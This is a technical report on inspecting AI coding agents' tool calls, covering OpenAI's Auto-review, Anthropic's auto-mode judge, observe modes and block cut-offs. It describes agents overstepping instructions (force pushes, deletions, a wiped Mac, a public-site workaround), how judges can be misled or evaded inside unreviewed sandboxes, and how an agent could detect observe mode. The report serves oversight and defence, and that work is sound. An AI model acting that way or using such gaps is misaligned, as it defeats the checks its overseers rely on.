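By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox where it can edit files and run commands in the project, but can't write elsewhere or use the network. Nobody reviews what it does within those limits. When it needs to go beyond them, it asks for permission, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the usual triggers: a shell command that needs wider access, a blocked network connection, an edit outside the permitted folders, a visit to a new website, and calls to outside tools whose settings require approval. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason, but the sandbox's limits still apply to everything else.

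Under this arrangement, only a small share of actions reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions did, and they note that the ratio depends on the task and the user's sandbox setup.

The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action. Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons for using a separate agent. Developers train the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat approvals as obstacles. An approval policy is also easier to test and improve when a separate model call applies it. The launch version used GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

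Under the policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can rate each request's risk and separately assess how far the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, but critical-risk actions can't. A high-risk action can proceed only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it. OpenAI (2026) describes the same approach in its own use of Codex, where the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

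The branch deletion would probably reach this reviewer too. Codex keeps a project's Git records read-only by default, so even deleting a local branch requires leaving the sandbox, and deleting one on the server also requires network access. If the reviewer rated the deletion as high-risk, "clean up old branches" would be weak authorisation, since the user named neither the server nor any branch, but at medium risk the agent could go ahead without clearer consent. A reviewer that underestimates the danger can therefore let an action through without properly checking whether the user authorised it. The same can happen in Anthropic's system, where the user's consent usually matters only after a block rule has matched.

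OpenAI, like Anthropic, interprets approvals narrowly. A user can overrule a denial, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the approval into account but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that type of denial.

### What each judge sees

The two companies made opposite choices about how much of the session to show the judge.

| Material from the session | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
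|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Outputs of those calls | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Extra facts | Project instructions, repository state, push destination | Read-only checks by the reviewer, made rarely |

The Anthropic column describes the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the judge. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the review as part of the agent's own requests to the model.

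Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't lead the judge to a bad decision. An agent that has decided to delete some branches may well have written that the user implicitly approved this, or that the branches are definitely its own. Either statement could be wrong, and a judge that reads it may accept it as true.

Prompt injections enter a session through tool outputs, so withholding those outputs from the judge keeps an attacker's text away from it. Anthropic argues that the judge rarely needs them. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The judge doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's tool call, and sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned is reason enough to block it. The working agent still reads the file, so a separate probe scans tool outputs and warns the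 agent when one looks like an attempt to hijack it.

Anthropic also tried giving the judge the agent's messages and the tool outputs, but the judge then performed worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. The company suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to present its actions favourably. A judge that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This is expected, because without the user's messages the two requests in the earlier table look identical, and the safe answer to both is to block. The evidence is thin, since the set contained only 52 real overeager actions and Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives. It also comes from one company's judge and prompt, so OpenAI's reviewer would not necessarily improve if it saw less.

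This protection leaves Anthropic's judge with less information about where things came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. In the branch case, the judge would see the deletion but not the list the agent retrieved, which might have shown who created each branch and when anyone last used it. OpenAI's reviewer could see such a list if the transcript included it, and might correctly approve removing branches that the user had described but not named. But it would also be exposed to anything misleading in that output or in the agent's account of it.

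The checks on repository state and push destination recover some of the information that Anthropic's judge loses. Claude Code collects these facts directly, so the judge doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of them. But the checks cover only the cases that Anthropic's engineers thought of, whereas OpenAI's reviewer can look up a missing fact itself.

Delegation creates another problem for a judge that relies on the user's messages. A coding agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that it starts and instructs. In the subagent's session, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the judge before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's own messages. The judge reviews the subagent's work at the end too, in case the subagent read something that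 diverted it from the task.

### Known limits

Consent seems to be harder for a model to judge than danger. Anthropic's judge let through 17% of the 52 overeager actions, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. In one, the user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the judge accepted this as permission for a force push. In another, it treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Nine cases are too few to show how often each kind of mistake occurs, but they suggest that longer lists of dangerous commands would not have prevented most of these misses.

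Anthropic states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing these cases, but the researchers don't expect this type of system ever to give firm guarantees. They add that it is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed.

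Honest agents can do damage inside the sandbox too. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* says harmful actions remain possible there, such as changing a program in the project folder that the user's editor later runs with full access. The two designs also treat an ordinary deletion differently. If an agent in Claude Code tries to delete a project's source folder from the shell, the command normally goes to the judge, and the default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. In Codex's default setup, the same command runs without review because it stays within the sandbox. The user could restore whatever Git had already saved, because the agent can't write to Git's records, but would lose any work done since then.

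## Why do vendors start in observe mode, and what does it reveal?

Observe mode lets a team find out from real calls how often an inspector would stop legitimate work, before a wrong verdict interrupts anyone. Reading the inspector's rules or a model judge's policy isn't enough to know this, because it depends on what the team's agents do. A rule against recursive deletion might match every few minutes for people who compile software but never for people who edit documents.

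### What happens to a call

According to AI Agent Assembly's *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode*, part of the manual for an open-source gateway, the gateway applies the same rules and reaches the same verdict in both modes. The modes differ only in what the gateway does next.

| Verdict | Enforce mode | Observe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The call runs | The call runs |
| Deny | The gateway blocks the call and returns an error | The call runs, and the gateway logs the denial |
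| Redact | The gateway removes the sensitive text | The text goes through unchanged, and the gateway logs the match |
| Ask for approval | The call waits for a person | The call runs, and the gateway logs the request |

Suppose Ana's agent deletes an old build, and her team has a rule that denies any command containing `rm -rf`. The folder disappears, as the agent intended, and the log gains an entry along these lines (simplified; the last three field names are the manual's own):

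```json
{ "agent": "ana-coding", "command": "rm -rf ./build",
  "shadow_decision": "deny", "shadow_reason": "matches rm -rf",
  "dry_run": true }
```

When Ana reads the entry, she can see that the deletion was harmless and narrow the rule. The agent gets no error and carries on as if the rule didn't exist. (The software does record the mode in a variable that the agent's process inherits, so an agent that looked there could learn that nothing would stop it.)

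AI Agent Assembly's comparison of observe mode to rolling back a database transaction is misleading, because a rollback undoes the change to the data, while observe mode logs the verdict without enforcing it. If the command had been `rm -rf ~/`, Ana would have lost her files even though the log correctly recorded a denial.

Security engineers were starting tools in observe mode long before AI agents existed. LevelBlue's *Handling False Positives and Creating Custom Rules* advises anyone who installs ModSecurity, an open-source firewall for web applications, to run it in detection-only mode first. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* describes a permissive mode in which SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, logs operations instead of denying them. Content Security Policy restricts what a web page may load, and browsers have supported a report-only form of it since 2013, according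 to *Report only*. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* says this form is for testing a policy and fixing violations before enforcing it.

### How the products differ

Cisco tells users of DefenseClaw to log everything and block nothing for the first week. According to its tuning guide, the operator then adjusts how much the gateway relies on fixed patterns, a model judge and a remote scanner. After that, the operator corrects individual rules, sets the severity that triggers a block, and finally turns on enforcement. For Claude Code, enforcement has a separate setting, so an operator who changes only the mode may find that the gateway still blocks nothing.

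CNCF recommends starting Prempti in monitor mode for "a few sessions" to see what the agent touches. But Prempti and AI Agent Assembly's gateway both enforce their rules unless the developer changes the mode. This is probably the safer default, because someone who forgets the setting will soon notice blocked commands but might never notice a log filling up with denials that had no effect.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud, also has a log-only setting. Its Policy feature, which checks tool calls at a gateway, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The feature also enforces policies by default, but AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an operator can set either one policy or the whole policy engine to log only. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*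 recommends doing so before enforcing policies, to avoid "unintended denials".

If only one policy is in log-only mode, the others keep blocking. AWS counts how often the new policy matched a request and how often it would have changed the decision. The second count is more useful, because a new rule may mostly match calls that an older rule already blocks. AWS calls this count the key signal for promoting a policy, because if it stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic.

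CrowdStrike's *Inspection Rules* describes a similar choice in AIDR, the company's product for inspecting AI traffic. An operator can put one inspection rule into Report Only Mode and leave the rest enforcing. AIDR then logs an alert where it would have blocked. If the rule would have masked some text, AIDR masks it in the log, while the user sees the original. Anyone reading the log therefore has to check for the status "Reported", or they may think AIDR protected data that went through unmasked.

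Rule order also matters in AIDR, because only the first inspection rule that matches an event applies to it. A report-only rule could therefore prevent an enforcing rule lower in the list from applying. AWS avoids this problem by evaluating its log-only policies alongside the active ones and keeping their results separate.

SafeAI, a software kit for developers who build agents, has no observe mode for dangerous commands. *Dangerous Command Detection* lists eight categories, including disk wipes, database deletions and force pushes, all of which SafeAI blocks from the start. A developer whose agent needs one of these operations has to write an exception with a higher priority. The patterns also match commands that aren't catastrophic, and one of SafeAI's examples flags the deletion of a folder in temporary storage. A team would discover such a false positive only when SafeAI stopped an agent.

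| Product | What can run without blocking | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| DefenseClaw | The whole guardrail | One week |
| Prempti | All rules together | A few sessions |
| AIDR | One inspection rule | None given |
| AgentCore Policy | One policy or the whole engine | Days or weeks |
| AI Agent Assembly | One policy or one agent | One week |
| SafeAI | Nothing, for dangerous commands | None |

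### What Snowflake found

Vendors seldom publish what their customers' logs contain. Snowflake, a cloud data company, released some figures from its own operations in October 2026. It was developing a detector that reads a whole session, including the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and it ran the detector on a frozen snapshot of internal data before letting it block anything. The detector looked mainly for people using agents to attack or misuse computer systems. In the version of the announcement online on 13 October, Snowflake reported a review of 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

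| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 unsettled cases turned out to be dangerous. If Snowflake had blocked every flagged session, it would have stopped about 27 authorised sessions for each confirmed detection. Most false alarms came from engineers doing defensive security reviews, troubleshooting or checking permissions, which involve many of the same steps as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence could make up for not knowing who had asked for the work and whether they were allowed to. The confirmed cases included both misuse by people and cases where agents had gone beyond their instructions. Some attempts had already been blocked,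 and others had taken effect.

These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because Snowflake didn't publish how many sessions the detector examined. The 561 false alarms would be about 0.6% of legitimate sessions if the snapshot held 100,000 sessions, and about 11% if it held 5,000. The figures don't give a miss rate either, because the reviewers looked only at flagged sessions. Snowflake warned against reading them as accuracy in production.

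By the next day, the company had rewritten the announcement and the 610 sessions were gone. In the new version, Snowflake describes a two-stage detector in which a light model screens every session and a stronger one reviews the suspicious ones with extra context, such as the user's role and authorised scope. It reports these results:

- Over three weeks, the detector examined about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to attack Snowflake's systems as a test. It found potentially risky activity by every one of them but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account.
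- Among about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineering staff, it flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled scanning a network.
- In live internal use, it processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36.

The new version omits the old figures, so readers can't tell whether Snowflake corrected them, improved the detector or chose a different test. The two sets don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The denominator in October's first version was flagged sessions. The later "three" is a number of people and the 12,000 is a number of sessions, so dividing one by the other isn't meaningful.

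The newer results suggest that information about authorisation removes many false alarms. But the test on the attack team can't show whether the detector would notice a team member who abused that authorisation. Snowflake had three other models check every session in its evaluation and sent their disagreements to people, so a danger that all of them overlooked would have been missed. Snowflake doesn't publish the precision of the roughly 36 daily flags.

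### How much logging a decision needs

Suppose a team logs 10,000 legitimate calls and finds that its inspector would have blocked 40, a measured false-positive rate of 0.4%. Chance alone makes such a count vary by roughly its square root, about 6, and a 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction. That gives a range of 28 to 52 wrongful blocks, or a true rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

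A short log with no false positives is only weak evidence that the false positive rate is low. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 600 legitimate calls is (1 − *p*)^600. At a rate of 0.5%, that chance is about 5%, so a clean log of 600 calls rules out only rates above about 0.5%. Dividing three by the number of calls gives this bound quickly. For an agent that makes 300 calls a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean three wrongful blocks every two days.

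At the same 300 calls a day, one developer generates 2,100 calls in a week. If the true false-positive rate is 0.4%, that week should produce about eight false positives, but a count of eight is compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 0.75%. Cisco's week is therefore long enough to measure the rate for a team of ten, but hardly for one person. Prempti's few sessions would expose a badly written rule but wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the rate.

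The arithmetic also assumes that calls are independent, but agents repeat calls. AI Agent Assembly's sample dashboard shows 47 denials, 31 of them from a single rule against `rm -rf`. If the same clean-up script triggered all 31, the team would have only one problem to fix. For the same reason, a log from many projects is more informative than an equally long log from one project.

Someone must also decide which flagged calls were legitimate, and that takes time. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, an AI triage agent examines the original request, the tool activity and the approvals before the security team reviews its analysis. It is quicker to rely on users' own approvals, but they are weak evidence that a call was legitimate. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and suspects that many do so by reflex.

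A list of would-be blocks contains no false negatives, which are dangerous calls that the inspector allowed. To find any, the team has to read the allowed calls too. AWS suggests sampling calls with low, middle and high inspector scores and labelling each one by hand. This helps with common mistakes, but dangerous calls may be too rare to turn up. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer's log of 2,100 calls has an 81% chance of containing none.

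### What observing cannot show

A blocked agent might find a safer method, ask the user, give up, or try a riskier route to the same goal. Observe mode lets the call run, so the log after the first would-be block doesn't show what the agent would have done under enforcement. A block could lead to the kind of workaround recorded in Anthropic's log, where the agent turned to a public site after an upload failed.

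Red Hat documents the effect in SELinux. In enforcing mode, SELinux may deny a program access to a directory, and the program stops there, leaving one denial in the log. In permissive mode, the program continues, reads the files in the directory and produces another denial for each. Similarly, an agent in observe mode may generate ten would-be blocks where enforcement would have produced one. Enforcement might also have led the agent to try something else, which never appears in the observe-mode log. The log also doesn't show how people would react to the blocks, such as whether they would switch the inspector off.

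Observe mode can also miss rare operations. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a widely used collection of rules for web firewalls. Its *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 6 tuning* (2026) recommends at least two weeks of detection mode for a fresh start and warns that teams have to test seldom-used administrative tasks by hand. For a coding agent, such tasks might include restoring a backup or moving a database, which a team may do twice a year. Wrongly blocking or approving either one could do serious damage.

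Rare attacks and accidents are harder to test for. Trębacz and colleagues used OpenAI's internal traffic to estimate how often Auto-review would approve actions that users had approved. That traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test safety, so they built synthetic cases. This imbalance can distort tuning, because a team that sees many false positives and hardly any harm will loosen the rules with nearly every change it makes. LevelBlue warns that removing a noisy firewall rule may expose a site to the attack the rule was meant to stop.

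The results also go out of date when either model changes. A new agent model may prefer different commands, work longer without pausing or take more initiative, in which case the old log no longer describes the agent. Replacing the judge's model has a similar effect on the verdicts. When Anthropic published a comparison with Codex, it acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could have changed the results. A team that replaces either model has good reason to return the affected rules to observe mode for a while, or at least to replay old calls through the new judge.

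### Which rules to enforce at once

An inspector in observe mode doesn't prevent any harm. In December 2025, Claude Code wiped a user's Mac. An inspector in observe mode might have logged a correct denial and then let the deletion proceed. The deletion might also have erased the log. OpenAI, for instance, stores Auto-review's transcripts in the user's home directory by default, so a similar deletion would erase them unless a copy existed elsewhere.

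This is a strong argument for enforcing a few rules from the first day. The best candidates cover actions that nobody can undo, that the inspector can detect from the arguments alone, and that agents almost never have a good reason to take. Deleting a home directory meets all three conditions. If the rule wrongly blocks a command, Ana loses a minute running it herself, but if enforcement is delayed by a week, she could lose everything on the machine. Rules that fail the last condition need a period of observation first. Examples are a block on all recursive deletes and SafeAI's rule against force pushes, which some developers use every day on their own branches.

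Products that set the mode for each rule or policy make this mixture easy. If a product has a single switch for all rules, an operator could instead enforce from the start but block only the most severe findings, so choosing the cut-off becomes part of the rollout.

Web-firewall operators can also avoid a gap in protection by letting the old rules keep blocking while the new ones check the same traffic and only log, a setup described by OWASP CRS. A team replacing permission prompts with an inspector could likewise leave the prompts on at first and compare the inspector's results with users' answers. The prompts would still stop some dangerous commands, though few if people click through them.

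Logging can also expose secrets. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a user whose password looks like a system command. Each login triggers a false alarm, and the firewall writes the password to its log in readable form. Tool calls often contain access tokens, so an inspector that logs every argument may create a new store of secrets. AI Agent Assembly says its gateway scans log entries for personal data before writing them.

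### When to stop observing

Observe mode can easily become permanent. Cassar, writing for the security vendor Peakhour, reports that teams faced with a noisy web firewall often leave it in log-only mode forever or disable each rule that causes a complaint. A team is less likely to do this if it decides in advance what would count as good enough to start blocking.

Red Hat's condition for SELinux is that no denials remain, which is realistic for a server that does the same things every day, but coding agents vary too much for that. AWS's condition is a sustained count of zero changed decisions, but a rule with a typo in its pattern would also score zero because it never matches anything. OWASP CRS addresses this by having the team check that the firewall still detects known attacks after tuning. It also calls for the trial to cover peak traffic and every critical workflow at least once, which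 measures coverage better than a number of days.

A team might first decide how many wrongful blocks it can tolerate from a tool-call inspector. If the limit is one per developer per day, and each developer's agent makes 300 calls a day, the false-positive rate must stay below 0.33%. A log with no false positives would need about 900 legitimate calls to support that. The log with 40 false positives in 10,000 calls would fail despite being far longer, because its estimated rate is 0.4%. The team would then narrow the rules responsible and measure again on new calls, since the rules will look good on the calls used to correct them. AI Agent Assembly likewise recommends another short period in observe mode after tuning.

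Operators can introduce enforcement gradually. netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* describes lowering a web firewall's score limit in steps and removing false alarms as they go. OWASP CRS keeps extra logging on for the first week of blocking to catch anything the trial missed. In AgentCore, an operator can move a troublesome policy back to log-only without deleting it. For policy edits made after enforcement begins, AI Agent Assembly suggests running the agent in observe mode and rejecting any edit that would block its usual work.

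### Staged releases at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI limited the early risk of their model judges by turning on blocking for a small group and then widening the group, rather than running the judges on everyone without blocking.

| Stage | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Tested internally; now the default for staff | Tested on traffic from March 2026, then deployed to staff |
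| Preview | 24 March 2026, for Team subscribers first | None described |
| General release | 10 July 2026 | Late April 2026, as an option |
| Default | 14 August 2026 for individual and Team plans | Users switch it on |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the preview and general-release dates for auto mode. During the preview, Anthropic recommended using auto mode only in isolated environments and warned that the judge might let risky actions through when the user's intent was unclear. Before making it the default, the company commissioned attacks on it, ran a controlled study with paid testers and analysed real sessions. Enterprise customers and developers using the API had to opt in for longer. In August, Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, but an update dated 22 October suggests that Enterprise customers were still waiting. The same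 update extended the default to most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

OpenAI's test on the March traffic resembled observe mode applied to past requests. Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had already approved and found that Auto-review would have approved 99.1% of them. They didn't have to wait for new data, and no user was wrongly blocked. But as with any log, the sample could only show how often Auto-review agreed with users' decisions, including any approvals they should not have given.

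Letting the judge block commands for a small group allowed OpenAI to watch how Codex responded to real denials, which observation alone can't show. OpenAI continues to track added delay, users' overrides and commands that the judge often flags. The ordinary sandbox and approval prompts still protected people outside the group unless they had switched these off.

The drawback is that the early group may not resemble later users. OpenAI's staff build AI systems and know Codex well, so their habits may be a poor guide to how a bank or hospital would use it. Such an organisation can partly make up for this by studying its own history. OpenAI suggests having Codex analyse saved Auto-review transcripts before changing the policy or permissions. However, those transcripts contain nothing about harm inside the sandbox.

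## At what level of suspicion should a call be blocked?

Once an operator turns on enforcement, the cut-off determines which of the inspector's findings stop a call. A lower cut-off blocks calls on slighter suspicion, which prevents more harm but also interrupts more ordinary work. The right level depends on how often agents make dangerous calls and how much worse it is to miss one than to block a safe one.

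### The cut-off in DefenseClaw

Cisco's gateway ranks every finding from 0 (none) to 4 (critical). According to Cisco's tuning guide, the gateway blocks at rank 3 and above by default, and raises an alert at rank 2. The table shows how many of Cisco's 128 default rules fall under each rank.

| Rank | Severity | Rules | Rules for shell commands | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Critical | 46 | 11 | Block |
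| 3 | High | 67 | 10 | Block |
| 2 | Medium | 9 | 0 | Alert |
| 1 | Low | 6 | 5 | Allow |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | Allow |

Lowering the block level to 2 would make nine more rules block. Three of them match files that may hold passwords or tokens, such as the shell's command history. The others match US phone numbers, a type of login token, two web services and two kinds of phrase typical of prompt injection. None is in the shell-command category, so lowering the level would not stop more destructive commands.

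The change could still block much ordinary work. Cisco's *data.json*, the reference page for the settings file, also lists text that suggests a secret, including `password=` and `token:`, and rates it medium. Programmers write such text all the time, so an agent building a login page might trigger a block. Every finding at rank 2 would now cause a block, so there would be no alerts unless the operator also lowered the alert level.

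At level 1, the gateway would block any use of `sudo` and any short Python program typed on the command line, both of which are routine for many developers. Raising the level to 4 would change the number of blocking rules much more, because all 67 high-severity rules would then only raise alerts. Those include the rules for reading a private SSH key and for uploading a file with `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network.

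Cisco's pages give different default block levels. *Defaults* lists 4 for the default profile and 2 for the strict one. The tuning guide gives 3, which matches the published settings file and *Actions matrix*, so 3 is probably right, but an operator would do well to check the active policy before relying on it.

### Severity and probability

A severity rank describes how bad the harm would be if the finding were correct, not how likely the finding is to be correct. Cisco's rule for UK NHS numbers has a confidence of 0.40, but its severity is high, so a match blocks the call by default. The rule for login tokens has a confidence of 0.70 and only raises an alert, because its severity is medium.

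Lakera, which sells guardrails for AI applications, offers four cut-off levels. They set how confident a detector must be before it reports a threat, regardless of how severe the threat is. The default is the strictest level, which Lakera calls "Paranoid". A "strict" setting can therefore work differently from one product to another.

A sensible cut-off depends on both how likely a call is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A 2% chance of losing data is worth an interruption if the data is a live database, but hardly worth one if it is a scratch file.

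### The cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. For a tool call, let *p* be the probability that the call is dangerous, C_fp the cost of a wrong block and C_miss the cost of a missed harm. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_fp

expected cost of allowing = p × C_miss

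Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp. Solving for *p* gives the cut-off:

block when p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

If missing a dangerous call is as bad as blocking a safe one, the inspector should block only calls that are more likely dangerous than not. If it is 99 times as bad, the inspector should block any call with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, even though most blocks near that cut-off will be mistakes.

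C_miss varies widely between actions. In a study of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. No single probability can be the right cut-off for all three. Ranking findings by severity is a crude way to allow for this, because an inspector can then block a critical finding on weaker evidence than a minor one.

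The rule also assumes that a block prevents the harm, which is false if the agent does the same damage in another way.

Instead of allowing or blocking a call, the inspector can ask a person. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which deals with poisoned documents in retrieval systems and not with tool calls, gives each referral to a person its own penalty, so that the system can't refer everything without consequence. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong block, 20 for a missed harm and 0.2 for a question. If the inspector can't ask, it should block calls with more than about a 5% chance of being harmful. If it can, the lowest expected penalty comes from allowing calls below 1%, asking about those between 1% and 80%, and blocking the rest. But this assumes that the person always answers correctly. Asking someone who approves everything adds the penalty for the question and prevents no harm.

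Few inspectors produce a score that an operator can use directly as *p*. A model's score may be accurate on a test set in which half the calls are dangerous but far too high in ordinary use, where hardly any are. Suppose a call scores 90% on such a test set, which means the odds of danger are 9 to 1. If only one call in 1,000 is dangerous in ordinary use, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An operator with a 1% cut-off should let that call run. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies the assumption that the score can be used as *p* as the one that fails in practice, because developers calibrate the score at one base rate and operators use it at another.

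### Auto mode's two stages

Auto mode's quick first stage is more cautious than the full two-stage check, so the error rates that Anthropic has published for each show two levels of caution in the same product:

| | Legitimate calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The three columns come from different datasets: 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 generated attempts to send data out. Combining them requires an assumption about how often calls are dangerous, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

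Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous and that the judge misses them at the same rate as it misses overeager actions. The first stage alone would wrongly block 8.5% of the 9,990 legitimate calls, or about 849, and catch 9.3 of the dangerous ones. Both stages together would wrongly block about 40 legitimate calls and catch 8.3 dangerous ones. Precision, the share of blocked calls that are dangerous, would rise from about 1% to 17%.

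The second stage therefore prevents about 809 wrong blocks and lets through about one more dangerous call. It is worth having unless missing one dangerous call does more harm than about 780 wrong blocks. The cost rule gives the same answer. About one of the roughly 810 calls that the second stage releases is dangerous, a probability of 0.13%, so releasing them is right as long as the cut-off is higher than that.

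The same arithmetic shows when other policies would be cheaper:

| Policy | Wrong blocks | Dangerous calls caught | Cheapest if one missed harm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every call | 0 | 0 | Less than 5 wrong blocks |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 5 to 780 |
| First stage alone | 849 | 9.3 | 780 to 14,000 |
| Block every call | 9,990 | 10 | More than 14,000 |

If a wrong block cost one minute of work, 780 of them would cost 13 hours. Many overeager actions do less damage than that, but the loss of a company's live database could easily do more. For an agent with access to such a database, the fast and suspicious first stage might be the better judge, although it would be simpler to take the access away. (Wrong blocks have costs besides lost minutes, and a later section deals with them.)

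The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed base rate of dangerous calls. With 100 dangerous calls in 10,000, the second stage would avoid about 802 wrong blocks but let through about 10 more dangerous calls, and the break-even point falls from 780 to about 77. With only one dangerous call, it rises to nearly 7,800. A team whose estimate of the base rate could be off by more than a factor of ten is therefore just as uncertain about its best cut-off.

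The break-even point also depends on the type of danger. At the miss rates for synthetic data theft, again with 10 dangerous calls, the second stage would be worth having until one missed harm was as bad as about 2,100 wrong blocks. The figure of 780 is based on a difference of about five actions out of 52. Anthropic also tuned the first stage to catch more of those same 52 actions than the second, so the first stage's 6.6% miss rate may be lower than it would be on new actions.

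### When danger is rare

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, was the first in that field to argue that most alarms are false when intrusions are rare. He credited the idea to earlier work on forecasting rain and earthquakes. He imagined a small computer network that logged a million records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, one record in 50,000 would be suspicious.

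On those assumptions, if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

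Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% is 400 times the rate Axelsson asked for. It is usable in the example because the assumed base rate is 50 times his, and because a block works without anyone's attention. Axelsson's alarms went to a security officer, who he thought would soon learn to ignore them. An automatic block stops a dangerous call even if the previous five blocks were mistakes. But Axelsson's worry fully applies if the verdict is to ask a person.

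Published precision figures are therefore hard to apply to everyday use. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a model judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision was 60% on a test set in which 8.1% of cases were rogue, a proportion that the paper describes as realistic. If only 0.1% of cases were rogue, the same judge's precision would be 1.7%. A set of static rules in the same test caught 86% of rogue behaviour but flagged 78% of harmless cases, so its precision was below 9% even with 8.1% of cases rogue.

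A good ranking of calls doesn't guarantee a good cut-off either. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With its cut-off set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were under attack. When 0.1% were under attack, an estimated 0.4% of its alerts were true.

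Another detector ranked sessions better, with an AUROC of 0.936, but a cut-off set to catch 80% of attacks caught only 68.2% on the test data. Precision also depended on which harmless sessions the researchers included, because the detectors flagged deliberately difficult ones more often than ordinary ones. A team that tests its cut-off only on easy harmless sessions will underestimate how many wrong blocks to expect.

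The number of wrong blocks depends on how they are defined. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a guard called Tool-Guard blocked 109 of the 1,541 calls it checked, and 32 harmless episodes, or 2.6%, contained at least one block. None of these blocks counted as false, because the benchmark counts a false block only if the guard stops an authorised call and never approves it later. A user who had to confirm an action before it ran might still count that as a wrong block. Under the cost rule, it is a wrong block, but C_fp is small if a quick confirmation lifts it.

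### Tuning without moving the cut-off

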